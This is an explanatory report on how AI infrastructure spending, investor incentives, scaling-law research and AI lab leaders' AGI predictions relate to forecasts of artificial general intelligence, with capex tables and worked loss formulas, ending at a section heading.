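# Scaling Laws, AGI Claims and What AI Investors Expect

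## What do investors' expectations have to do with AGI forecasts?

Technology companies, and the funds and lenders behind them, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on artificial intelligence, mostly before earning the profits that would repay it. Meanwhile, forecasters have been trying to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can, will arrive. They usually express a forecast as a probability distribution, which gives, for example, the chance that AGI arrives by 2030, the chance that it arrives by 2040, and the chance that it never arrives.

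Investors want to know whether they will make a profit, while forecasters want to know what machines will be able to do. Investors could profit without AGI, or fail to profit even if it arrives. But both groups study the same test results and listen to the same laboratory heads, and much of the investors' money pays for computing power, which developers need to build more capable systems. A forecaster who sees spending double has to work out whether AGI is now likely to come sooner, or whether investors are only reacting to evidence that the forecast already includes.

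### How much the companies are spending

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of the five companies that build most of the AI infrastructure: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets, here mainly chips, data centers and power supply.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
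|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined capex ($ billions) | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The figures through 2025 come from annual reports. Those for 2026 are management forecasts, except Microsoft's, which comes from analysts' compilations of remarks on earnings calls. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figures from signed contracts and lease commitments, since no company had issued formal guidance for that year. They use the series to calibrate a model of how large a productivity gain would justify the spending.

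The series is a rough measure of AI investment. It includes ordinary cloud servers and Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out Elon Musk's xAI and companies that rent out chips, such as CoreWeave. Wachter and Wachter estimate that these companies would together add about $95 billion in 2026. Part of the near-doubling from 2025 to 2026 also comes from a change in the periods covered. Microsoft's and Oracle's figures cover fiscal years up to 2025 but roughly the calendar year in 2026, so their last increase includes about eighteen months of growth. The combined figure for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which report by calendar year throughout, rises by 75 percent, compared with 98 percent for all five companies.

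The 2026 forecast has held up, and if anything it now looks low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the guidance four of the companies had given by the end of October.

| 2026 capex ($ billions) | Wachter and Wachter | Guidance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 135 | 135–145 |
| Four companies | 690 | 720–740 |

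Oracle is harder to compare because its annual spending target covers the fiscal year ending in May 2027 and includes advance payments for components. CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears* gave the target as $90–95 billion, and Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours* divided it into $70 billion of capex and $20–25 billion of advance payments. The capex part is close to the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter entered for calendar 2026. Using that $65 billion for Oracle and the October guidance for the other four companies gives a total of about $795 billion, 5 percent above the forecast. The companies have promised further increases for 2027 without giving numbers, and Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend a trillion dollars together that year.

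### Who puts up the money

The boards and executives of these companies make the largest decisions. They have profitable businesses to fall back on, and they can turn a data center over to ordinary cloud customers if AI disappoints. For years they paid for construction out of operating cash flow, but they now have less of that cash left over. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta (cash from operations minus capex) fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. They also can't easily stop spending, since Alphabet alone reported future purchase commitments of $924 billion.

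The companies differ in what they say they are buying. Amazon's management told analysts that its cloud division could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, a claim about customers that doesn't depend on AGI. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence, recorded none for Amazon or Alphabet. But Meta (2026) opened its October results with a statement from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone".

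Some of the cloud companies also own shares in AI laboratories. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a polemical preprint, describes a loop in which a cloud company invests in a laboratory, the laboratory spends the money on computing, and much of it returns to the cloud company as revenue. This revenue is weaker evidence of demand than revenue from an unconnected customer.

Venture funds and sovereign wealth funds (which invest a government's national savings) can buy shares in private laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These funds usually have no cloud business that could offset a loss or earn money from the laboratory's computing. A venture fund typically expects many of its holdings to fail and a few to multiply in value, so a small chance of an enormous payoff suits it better than almost anyone else in the chain. A sovereign fund can wait longer for a return, and its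 government may also want access to the technology.

Lenders are in nearly the opposite position, because the most they can earn is the agreed interest. They have also become very important. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026) put the big cloud companies' bond issues at about $120 billion in 2025, against an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and the first half of 2026 alone surpassed the 2025 figure. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital will supply more than half of roughly $2.9 trillion of investment over 2025–2028. Much of it pays for buildings that a developer owns and a large technology company leases. The laboratories mostly have no credit rating, so they get their computing through the large companies and in effect rely on those companies' creditworthiness. Someone who lends against a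 data center leased to Microsoft is betting mainly that Microsoft will pay its rent, so the loan is weak evidence of what the lender thinks about AGI.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compared loans from private credit funds (lenders outside the banking system) to AI companies and to other borrowers (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). The AI companies paid 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate and the others paid 6.1, which makes AI look like an average risk, while share prices implied outsized profits. The economists conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate future cash flows. But lenders and shareholders could both be right, because a company can have an ordinary chance of default and a small chance of vast profits, which lenders would not share. The loans also averaged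 $169 million, so most of the borrowers are not the giants whose share prices have drawn attention.

Public shareholders can sell at any moment, and executives watch the share price, although shareholders do not approve individual data centers. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, described a split reaction to the October results. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day, a loss of $500 billion, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled, while Microsoft's rose about 4 percent. Alphabet had also missed earnings estimates and its search business had slowed, so the fall does not show what shareholders think about AGI. Shareholders sometimes also fund construction directly. Oracle (2026), for example, raised $20 billion in one quarter by selling new stock.

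### Why the date matters as well as the chance

All of these investors weigh an expected return, the probability-weighted average payoff of an investment relative to its cost. Because money later is worth less than money now, they also discount the payoff for the wait. For a bet that pays only if AGI arrives, the calculation is

value today = probability × payoff ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Suppose a fund invests $100 million in a stake that will be worth $1 billion if AGI arrives and nothing if it does not. The fund gives AGI a 20 percent chance, so the probability-weighted payoff is $200 million, twice the cost. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a return of 15 percent a year on AI capital. At that rate, the stake is worth $99 million today if the payoff would come in five years, so the fund roughly breaks even. If the payoff would come in ten years, the stake is worth $49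 million. Keeping the five-year date but cutting the chance of AGI to 10 percent would lower the value by about the same amount. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a delay of about seven years halves the value, and at 25 percent, a delay of about three years does.

A real investor considers a spread of possible dates for AGI and adds up the discounted payoffs over all of them. An AGI forecast supplies that spread of dates.

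The date matters even more to hardware buyers, because hardware wears out or becomes outdated. Alphabet assigns its servers and networking equipment a useful life of about six years, and Wachter and Wachter assume four years for AI chips. If AGI arrives in 2040, it will enrich the owners of the chips in use then. Someone who buys chips in 2026 has to earn the money back by about 2032, from AGI or something more modest, whereas a shareholder in an AI laboratory still has a claim on its earnings in 2040.

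The formula needs a second term for the world without AGI, and for many investors that term is the larger one. A company that expects ordinary cloud customers to cover its costs can build without any view on AGI. A lender collects the same interest whether or not AGI comes, provided the borrower survives. The AI loans that Aldasoro and colleagues studied ran for 4.7 years on average, so lenders have little reason to consider the distant future. A venture fund that invests a given sum may therefore believe strongly in early AGI, while a pension fund that lends the same sum may have almost no belief in it.

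### Why forecasters watch the money

Many AGI forecasts take computing power as an input. The forecaster estimates how much computation AGI would require, or how fast AI improves as computation grows, and then projects how much computation developers will be able to afford. That last step depends on spending, because the amount of computation developers can buy is the money they spend divided by the price.

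Data-center builders measure size by power draw, and estimates of the price per gigawatt differ widely. Wachter and Wachter use $12.5 billion, while Van Nieuwerburgh prices a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. If the whole $755 billion forecast for 2026 went into AI data centers, it would buy 60 gigawatts at the lower price and 18 at the higher. The lower figure seems to leave out the chips, since Van Nieuwerburgh puts the building and its power supply at $13 billion per gigawatt and the computing equipment at another $28 billion.

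Higher spending can also buy less than it seems to. Meta attributed part of an increase in its 2026 budget to higher component prices, which means paying more for the same machines. Connecting a large site to the electricity grid can take years. Companies will also use some of the new capacity to answer users' queries, which brings in revenue but does not train the next model.

Forecasters can model spending as exogenous or endogenous. If spending is exogenous, the forecaster sets its path in advance, for example 40 percent growth a year until 2030, and that path stays the same however well or badly AI turns out. If spending is endogenous, each year's investment is calculated from the progress AI has made and the returns that investors expect. Investment is endogenous in Wachter and Wachter's model, though its subject is economic growth. Companies in the model add capital until the expected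 gain from one more dollar just covers its cost, so a higher probability of a productivity boom raises investment.

Whether a forecast treats spending as exogenous or endogenous matters most when AI progress is unexpectedly fast or slow. Exogenous spending doesn't respond to results, so a run of disappointing AI models leaves the next year's budget unchanged. If spending is endogenous, investors respond to the same disappointment by cutting the budget, which buys less computing and slows progress further, while a success raises the budget and speeds progress up. This makes both very early and very late dates for AGI more likely than in a forecasting model that holds the budget fixed.

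### Three possible links

Two quantities can move together because a third factor moves both, even if neither affects the other. Cold weather, for example, raises both heating bills and glove sales. Someone who sees gloves selling out can reasonably guess that heating bills are up, but giving away free gloves would not increase gas use. Someone who already knows the temperature would learn almost nothing more about heating bills from glove sales.

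AI spending and AGI forecasts may respond to the same evidence without influencing each other. When a new model does far better than its predecessor on difficult tasks, investors raise their estimate of what AI will earn and spend more, while forecasters move their dates for AGI earlier. If this were the whole explanation, a forecaster who had already studied the model's results should not move the date again on hearing that Microsoft had studied them too. Microsoft's spending would still be useful evidence to someone who had not seen the results, or who suspected that Microsoft had seen more than the public.

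Spending may also speed up AI, because it buys the computing power that developers use to train models and run experiments. This effect does not depend on investors' reasons for spending. A tax break that led companies to build more data centers would bring AGI closer even if nobody's opinion of AI had changed. Spending can also fall without a change in opinion. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, while its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. The computing power will arrive later, even though the cut is not a sign of lost faith in AI.

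Finally, forecasts may persuade investors. A fund manager who reads that AGI is likely within five years can assume a higher probability and an earlier date when calculating expected returns, which can make a bet that looked poor look good. Forecasts also influence research on investment. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a further productivity boom in each of two years near the end of the decade, and they justify this much uncertainty by citing AGI forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. A forecaster who treated their growth scenarios as new evidence about AGI would partly be relying on other forecasters' opinions.

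All three links can operate at once, and they can form a loop: a forecast attracts money, the money buys computing power, and the resulting better models change the next forecast. The order of events does little to show which links are at work. If forecasts shift in March and budgets rise in June, the boards may have acted on the forecasts, or forecasters and boards may both have responded to a model released in February, with the boards taking longer to act. Spending changes caused by something unrelated to AI's prospects, such as a tax break or a late delivery, are more informative, because they can affect when AGI arrives only through computing power.

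## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

The best-tested reason to expect AI spending to pay off comes from the laboratories' own training runs. A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is its average prediction error, so lower is better. Researchers noticed that loss falls along a smooth curve as they use larger models, more text and more computing power. They could therefore fit a formula, called a scaling law, to cheap runs and use it to estimate the loss of an expensive run before paying for it.

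Companies can rarely offer investors such a prediction. But the formula predicts a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, and investors have to judge for themselves whether a lower loss will lead to products that customers buy.

### From small models to GPT-4

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion. One of the researchers, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. The loss followed a power law in model size, amount of text and computing power (compute). Multiplying any one of these by a fixed factor multiplied the loss by a fixed factor, as long as the other two weren't limiting the model. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by only about 5 percent, and using ten times the compute lowered it by only about 11 percent. The pattern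 held across more than six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of flattening at the upper end, but Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

Their advice on how to use more compute turned out to be wrong. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens, and outperformed it on a wide range of tests.

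Part of the earlier error came from judging models partway through long training runs, when their loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end at that point. Many of the models were also very small. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes later studies that traced some of the remaining disagreement to which parameters each team had counted. Although the 2020 curve was smooth, companies that followed it misspent money on several very large models that, by Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate, were trained on far too little text.

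According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company's engineers fitted a scaling-law curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to predict its final loss on internal code excluded from the training data, and the prediction was highly accurate. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to finished runs, because the engineers could not adjust the curve after seeing the result. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise.

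### Working the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their runs in one formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In this formula the loss cannot fall below 1.69, and Hoffmann and colleagues interpret that floor as the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model could remove. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training on limited text.

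For Chinchilla, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text would take about a hundred times the compute, because compute is roughly 6 × N × D. The two terms would shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss would fall to about 1.81.

That improvement is small relative to the total loss, which falls by 6 percent, but large relative to the part above the floor, which halves and is the only part a developer can reduce. The probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14 percent to about 16 percent (as a geometric average), and even a model at the floor would reach only 18 percent. Another hundredfold increase would roughly halve the part above the floor again, lowering the loss by 0.06 instead of 0.12.

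The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with expert advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years. The report puts the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million, so a run a hundred times larger would cost about $50 billion if the price of compute stayed the same. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, which is near the middle of the estimates the report cites, the equivalent of a hundredfold increase would take under two years.

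### How far to trust the constants

The constants in the formula match the published paper, but they are not the best fit to its data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs by reading the positions and colors of points in one of the paper's graphs. Working at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, they fitted the same kind of formula and got

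L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They found two causes for the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their published exponents, which matters when the number being raised to that power is in the billions. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a third set of constants, fitted to a public collection of web text called C4. Applied to the same example, the three formulas give these losses:

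| Predicted loss | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute | 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.85 |
| C4 text | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.90 |

The C4 losses are for different text, so only the size of the drop can be compared with the other rows. The loss drops by 0.09 over the first hundredfold increase, the same as in the re-estimated formula and about 30 percent less than in the original. The original constants also predict a loss for the larger model slightly below the lowest loss the re-estimated formula allows, so an investor who took the published formula literally would have expected more improvement than is possible under the better fit.

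The practical advice to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter has held up better. Chinchilla used that ratio, although the original constants imply about 70. The re-estimated constants imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. Schaeffer and colleagues then found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by as much as 15 percent, but they got about 20 every time they refitted the formula under a different interpretation. This ratio minimizes the loss for a given training budget, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, developers often train a small model on far more text because it is cheaper to run once customers start using it.

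A more serious problem for anyone planning a very large run is extrapolation. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the formula described Hoffmann and colleagues' runs well when fitted to all of them. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for runs with up to 50 times the compute were worse, and they deteriorated as the gap widened. Modern applications involve far larger gaps. The largest fixed compute budget in the 2022 experiments was 3 × 10^21 operations. Chinchilla used about 200 times that, and the hundredfold larger model in the example would use 20,000 times as much. The largest runs today have probably used even more, over 10^26 operations.

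The loss itself can still be predicted. Li and Maddison's own formula, which also accounts for how the training text is divided into batches, predicted losses well at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs it was fitted to, though they tested it only on models of up to 2 billion parameters. The laboratories can also fit new curves to their own recent runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but outside investors mostly can't see those curves.

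### From a lower loss to a profit

To predict a return from the formula, an investor has to assume five things: that a lower loss brings higher scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), that models with higher scores do more useful work, that customers will pay for the work, that the seller will keep enough of what they pay, and that what it keeps will cover the cost of the capital. An investor who was 80 percent sure of each assumption, and treated them as independent, would be only 33 percent sure of all five.

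The evidence is best for the link between scaling and test scores. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Despite that small difference, Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds a similar relationship between compute and success on grade-school mathematics problems. Scores rose faster with compute when the model had more attempts at each problem.

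Averages are easier to predict than particular abilities, though. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 policy paper, described the loss as an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks, because models got worse at some tasks as they grew and suddenly improved at others. GPT-4's exam results were similarly uneven. It passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10 percent. On Advanced Placement English Literature, both got a 2 out of 5. On one American high-school mathematics contest, GPT-4 doubled its predecessor's score from 30 to 60 out of 150, but on the version for younger students the score dropped from 36 to 30. An investor hoping for a product that does something new cares most about the hardest problems, but OpenAI's HumanEval forecast left out the 15 hardest because the small models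 solved them too rarely to allow extrapolation.

A higher benchmark score is an uncertain measure of how much useful work a model can do. Many developers may have trained their models on the test questions, which would inflate the scores, and most do not check for this or report it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to put considerable effort into improving its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another study, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on complex tasks when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. That study used tools from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Many other studies have found that AI helps. But Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers still poorly understand how benchmarks relate to real-world performance.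 Even a precise forecast of next year's scores would therefore leave the effect on productivity uncertain.

Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, so customers are clearly paying for something. But some of the cloud companies' AI revenue comes from laboratories they have financed, and sales figures don't show how much more customers would pay for a better model. The value of the labor that AI might replace sets an upper limit on that amount, but the price is usually far lower because customers can choose a cheaper model or keep doing the work the old way.

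Predictability may reduce the seller's share. If one company can use a formula to buy a known improvement, so can every well-funded rival. Later imitators also pay less. If efficiency triples each year, a model that costs $500 million to train this year would cost about $170 million next year. A laboratory therefore has little time to earn back the cost of a new model before competitors can offer something similar, unless it has another advantage, such as secret methods or customers who find it hard to switch.

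Finally, the remaining income has to repay the capital. Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of 15 percent a year and a four-year life for chips. On those assumptions, every $100 of chips has to bring in about $35 a year after running costs. There is little evidence yet on whether it will, because most of the chips are too new to judge. Free cash flow at the four largest spenders has fallen sharply, but it would fall in any construction boom, including one that later paid off.

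### What investors heard

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made three claims about AI in *Three Observations*, an essay from February 2025. The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. The third is that the "socioeconomic value" of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential, meaning it grows faster than any fixed rate of compounding. He concluded that "we see no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future."

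Scaling research supports something close to the first observation, that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Loss falls by a little less each time because it approaches a floor, so Altman must have a broader measure of intelligence in mind. Taken alone, the observation is discouraging for an investor, who has to pay ten times as much for each step as for the last.

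Whether value keeps pace with spending therefore depends on the third observation. Suppose each step doubles the value of the AI. Spending a hundred times as much then buys two steps and four times the value, so the value per dollar drops to one twenty-fifth of what it was. To keep pace with spending, value would have to grow tenfold with each step. Super-exponential growth would eventually exceed that rate, but the essay contains no measurements of how value relates to intelligence, and there is no agreed scale for either.

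Altman also refers to the value for society, which can be enormous without being profitable for the seller. His second observation supports this distinction, because a company whose prices fall tenfold has to sell ten times as much to keep its revenue constant. He reports that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, and expects lower prices to lead to much more use. Later in the essay he compares AI with the transistor, which might alarm a shareholder even if it could reassure a government, because the transistor's gains spread so widely that people rarely think about transistor companies.

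Bengio and colleagues write that the consistency of scaling laws has led many developers and investors to treat them as useful guidance, including for major investment decisions. They warn that the laws describe patterns in past data that may break down at larger scales, and predict technical measures rather than value to users.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that additional scale may not always bring proportionate economic value. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved by about as much as scaling laws predicted. They also note that OpenAI probably trained its successor, GPT-5, with less compute, and that GPT-5 did better on a range of benchmarks. GPT-4.5 illustrates how an investment can fail even when the scaling law holds, if the company finds a cheaper way to get better results. But one discontinued product can't establish a general rule, and OpenAI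 may have withdrawn it mainly because of the cost of running it.

### Are the returns diminishing?

Nobody disputes that returns to compute diminish when measured by loss. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, each additional unit of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. People disagree about whether returns also diminish when measured by what AI can do, and whether developers can avoid this by using compute differently.

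Shukla (2025) makes the pessimistic case in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, writing partly for venture capitalists. He plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training compute and fits an S-shaped curve. On that curve, a tenfold increase in compute from the scale of recent frontier models adds about 12 percentage points, the next tenfold increase adds about 3, and later ones add less than 1 each. He advises investors to stop paying for bigger models and look for companies that would prosper even if models barely improved.

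The calculation only weakly supports the advice. An S-shaped curve flattens by construction, and so do scores on any test with a maximum, since a model that gets 90 percent right can gain at most 10 more points, whatever else it learns to do. Shukla fixed the curve using data from only two models. He also treats 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula it is the exponent for the number of parameters. The corresponding exponent for compute is about 0.15. With 0.34, each tenfold increase in compute would reduce the loss by less than half as much as the previous one, and with 0.15, by 70 percent as much.

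Scores on harder tests have not flattened as his curve suggests. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned to be difficult for machines. When Epoch introduced its hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the tier. Scores on this tier will now flatten too, because almost no problems are left to solve.

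Much of the recent progress comes from methods that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula doesn't cover. In reasoning training, a model works through mathematics or programming problems step by step, a program checks the results, and the developer trains the model further on the attempts that succeeded. Developers also let models use more compute when answering, to write out a long chain of reasoning or compare several solutions. Bengio and colleagues show that one model's scores on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions rise substantially as it spends longer on each answer. A company can therefore improve its models even if larger training runs on ordinary text help little.

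Most of the evidence for these methods comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and experts disagree about how well the skills carry over to other fields. A company pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for longer reasoning with every question. If a better answer takes ten times the compute, customers have to value it enough to cover that cost each time.

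Two measures show the combined effect of all the methods over several years. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate (here 50 percent). Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which only the differences between scores are meaningful.

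| Model | Date | Time horizon | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

The horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR added it in May. The index values come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

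In its January data, METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter 80 percent horizon. Such figures quickly become outdated, and as recently as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best 50 percent horizon at just over two hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and its tasks leave out much of what makes real jobs difficult, such as incomplete information and coordination with others.

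Neither measure shows a slowdown over time. Epoch's index rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and by 24.7 points in the 21 months from o1 to GPT-6 Astra. On these measures, at least, predictions in 2024 that progress was about to stall were wrong.

Spending grew faster than the index, though. The five big infrastructure companies' capital expenditure was about $376 billion for 2023 and 2024, and it should be about three times that for 2025 and 2026. The index gained one and a half times as many points in the second period as in the first, so each point cost about twice as much. This comparison is crude, since much of the money doesn't go into training, and some of the data centers started in 2026 will train models that don't exist yet. Still, it fits Altman's first observation, which implies that steady progress takes rapidly growing resources.

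The time horizon gives a more favorable picture. A doubling every four months is an eightfold increase in a year, faster than the fivefold growth in training compute. Returns therefore grow when measured by the time horizon, but diminish when measured by the index. Which measure is the better guide to revenue depends on what customers will pay for. It may be the horizon if a system that can work alone for two days is worth far more to them than one that can work for two hours. It may be the index if they mostly want slightly better answers to the questions they already ask, and then each improvement will cost more than the last. A forecaster who only wants to know when AGI will arrive doesn't have to settle this and can look at progress per year, for as long as investors keep paying for it.

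## What have AI lab leaders told investors about AGI?

Scaling laws don't predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows how low a model's loss would have to fall before the model could do everything people can. The most quoted dates are estimates by executives who are raising money.

These executives don't share a definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Amodei avoids the term and writes about "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Musk usually talks about AI that is smarter than any human.

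### A record of dates

In 2019, shortly before Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI, Altman told an audience in San Francisco that the company had no idea how it would earn a return. He said that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to earn one. OpenAI later advised investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

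Anthropic gave its investors something closer to a timetable. TechCrunch obtained the deck for its 2023 funding round, and Central Point News reprinted the story as *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*. The company hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and planned to spend about $1 billion over eighteen months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch later.

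In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Anthropic was firmer in March 2025, telling the White House it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, which would mean 2027 or early 2028, but again that it might take considerably longer. Longport reported him as saying that AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential trend continued, which he called uncertain despite its ten-year record.

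Altman has been vaguer about dates. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might arrive in "a few thousand days". In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

Musk has given the most definite dates. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the following year, or within two years. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, makes such predictions as an investor. In October 2023 he said AGI would arrive within ten years, and in June 2024 he told his shareholders that AI 10,000 times smarter than people would arrive within ten years. SoftBank has since put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI.

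| Statement | Prediction | Due | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people | By 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic's deck, 2023 | Models begin to automate large parts of the economy | 2025–26 | Partly true, mainly in programming |
| Son, October 2023 | AGI | By 2033 | Open |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | By April 2026 | Missed |
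| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence possible | Early 2030s | Open |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | Has not arrived |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | By September 2025 | Late |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Nearly due |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | 2027 at the earliest | Open |

Anthropic would gain a great deal from announcing that powerful AI had arrived, but in the autumn of 2026 it still described powerful AI to investors as yet to come. This supports the word "missed", though someone could dispute it because models now beat nearly everyone on many tests.

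Amodei's forecast about code is the most useful entry because his own company could measure the result. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of the code it merged at more than 80 percent. So even at the company best placed to prove him right, the share was still below his figure, or had only just reached it, well over half a year after the deadline. He was still much closer than anyone who had expected the share to stay in single digits.

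The "as early as" dates are harder to score, because only an arrival before the date would prove them wrong. But they do get pushed back. In October 2024, Amodei's earliest date was the start of 2026, about fifteen months away. In January 2026, his earliest date was still twelve months away.

### When a contract depends on AGI

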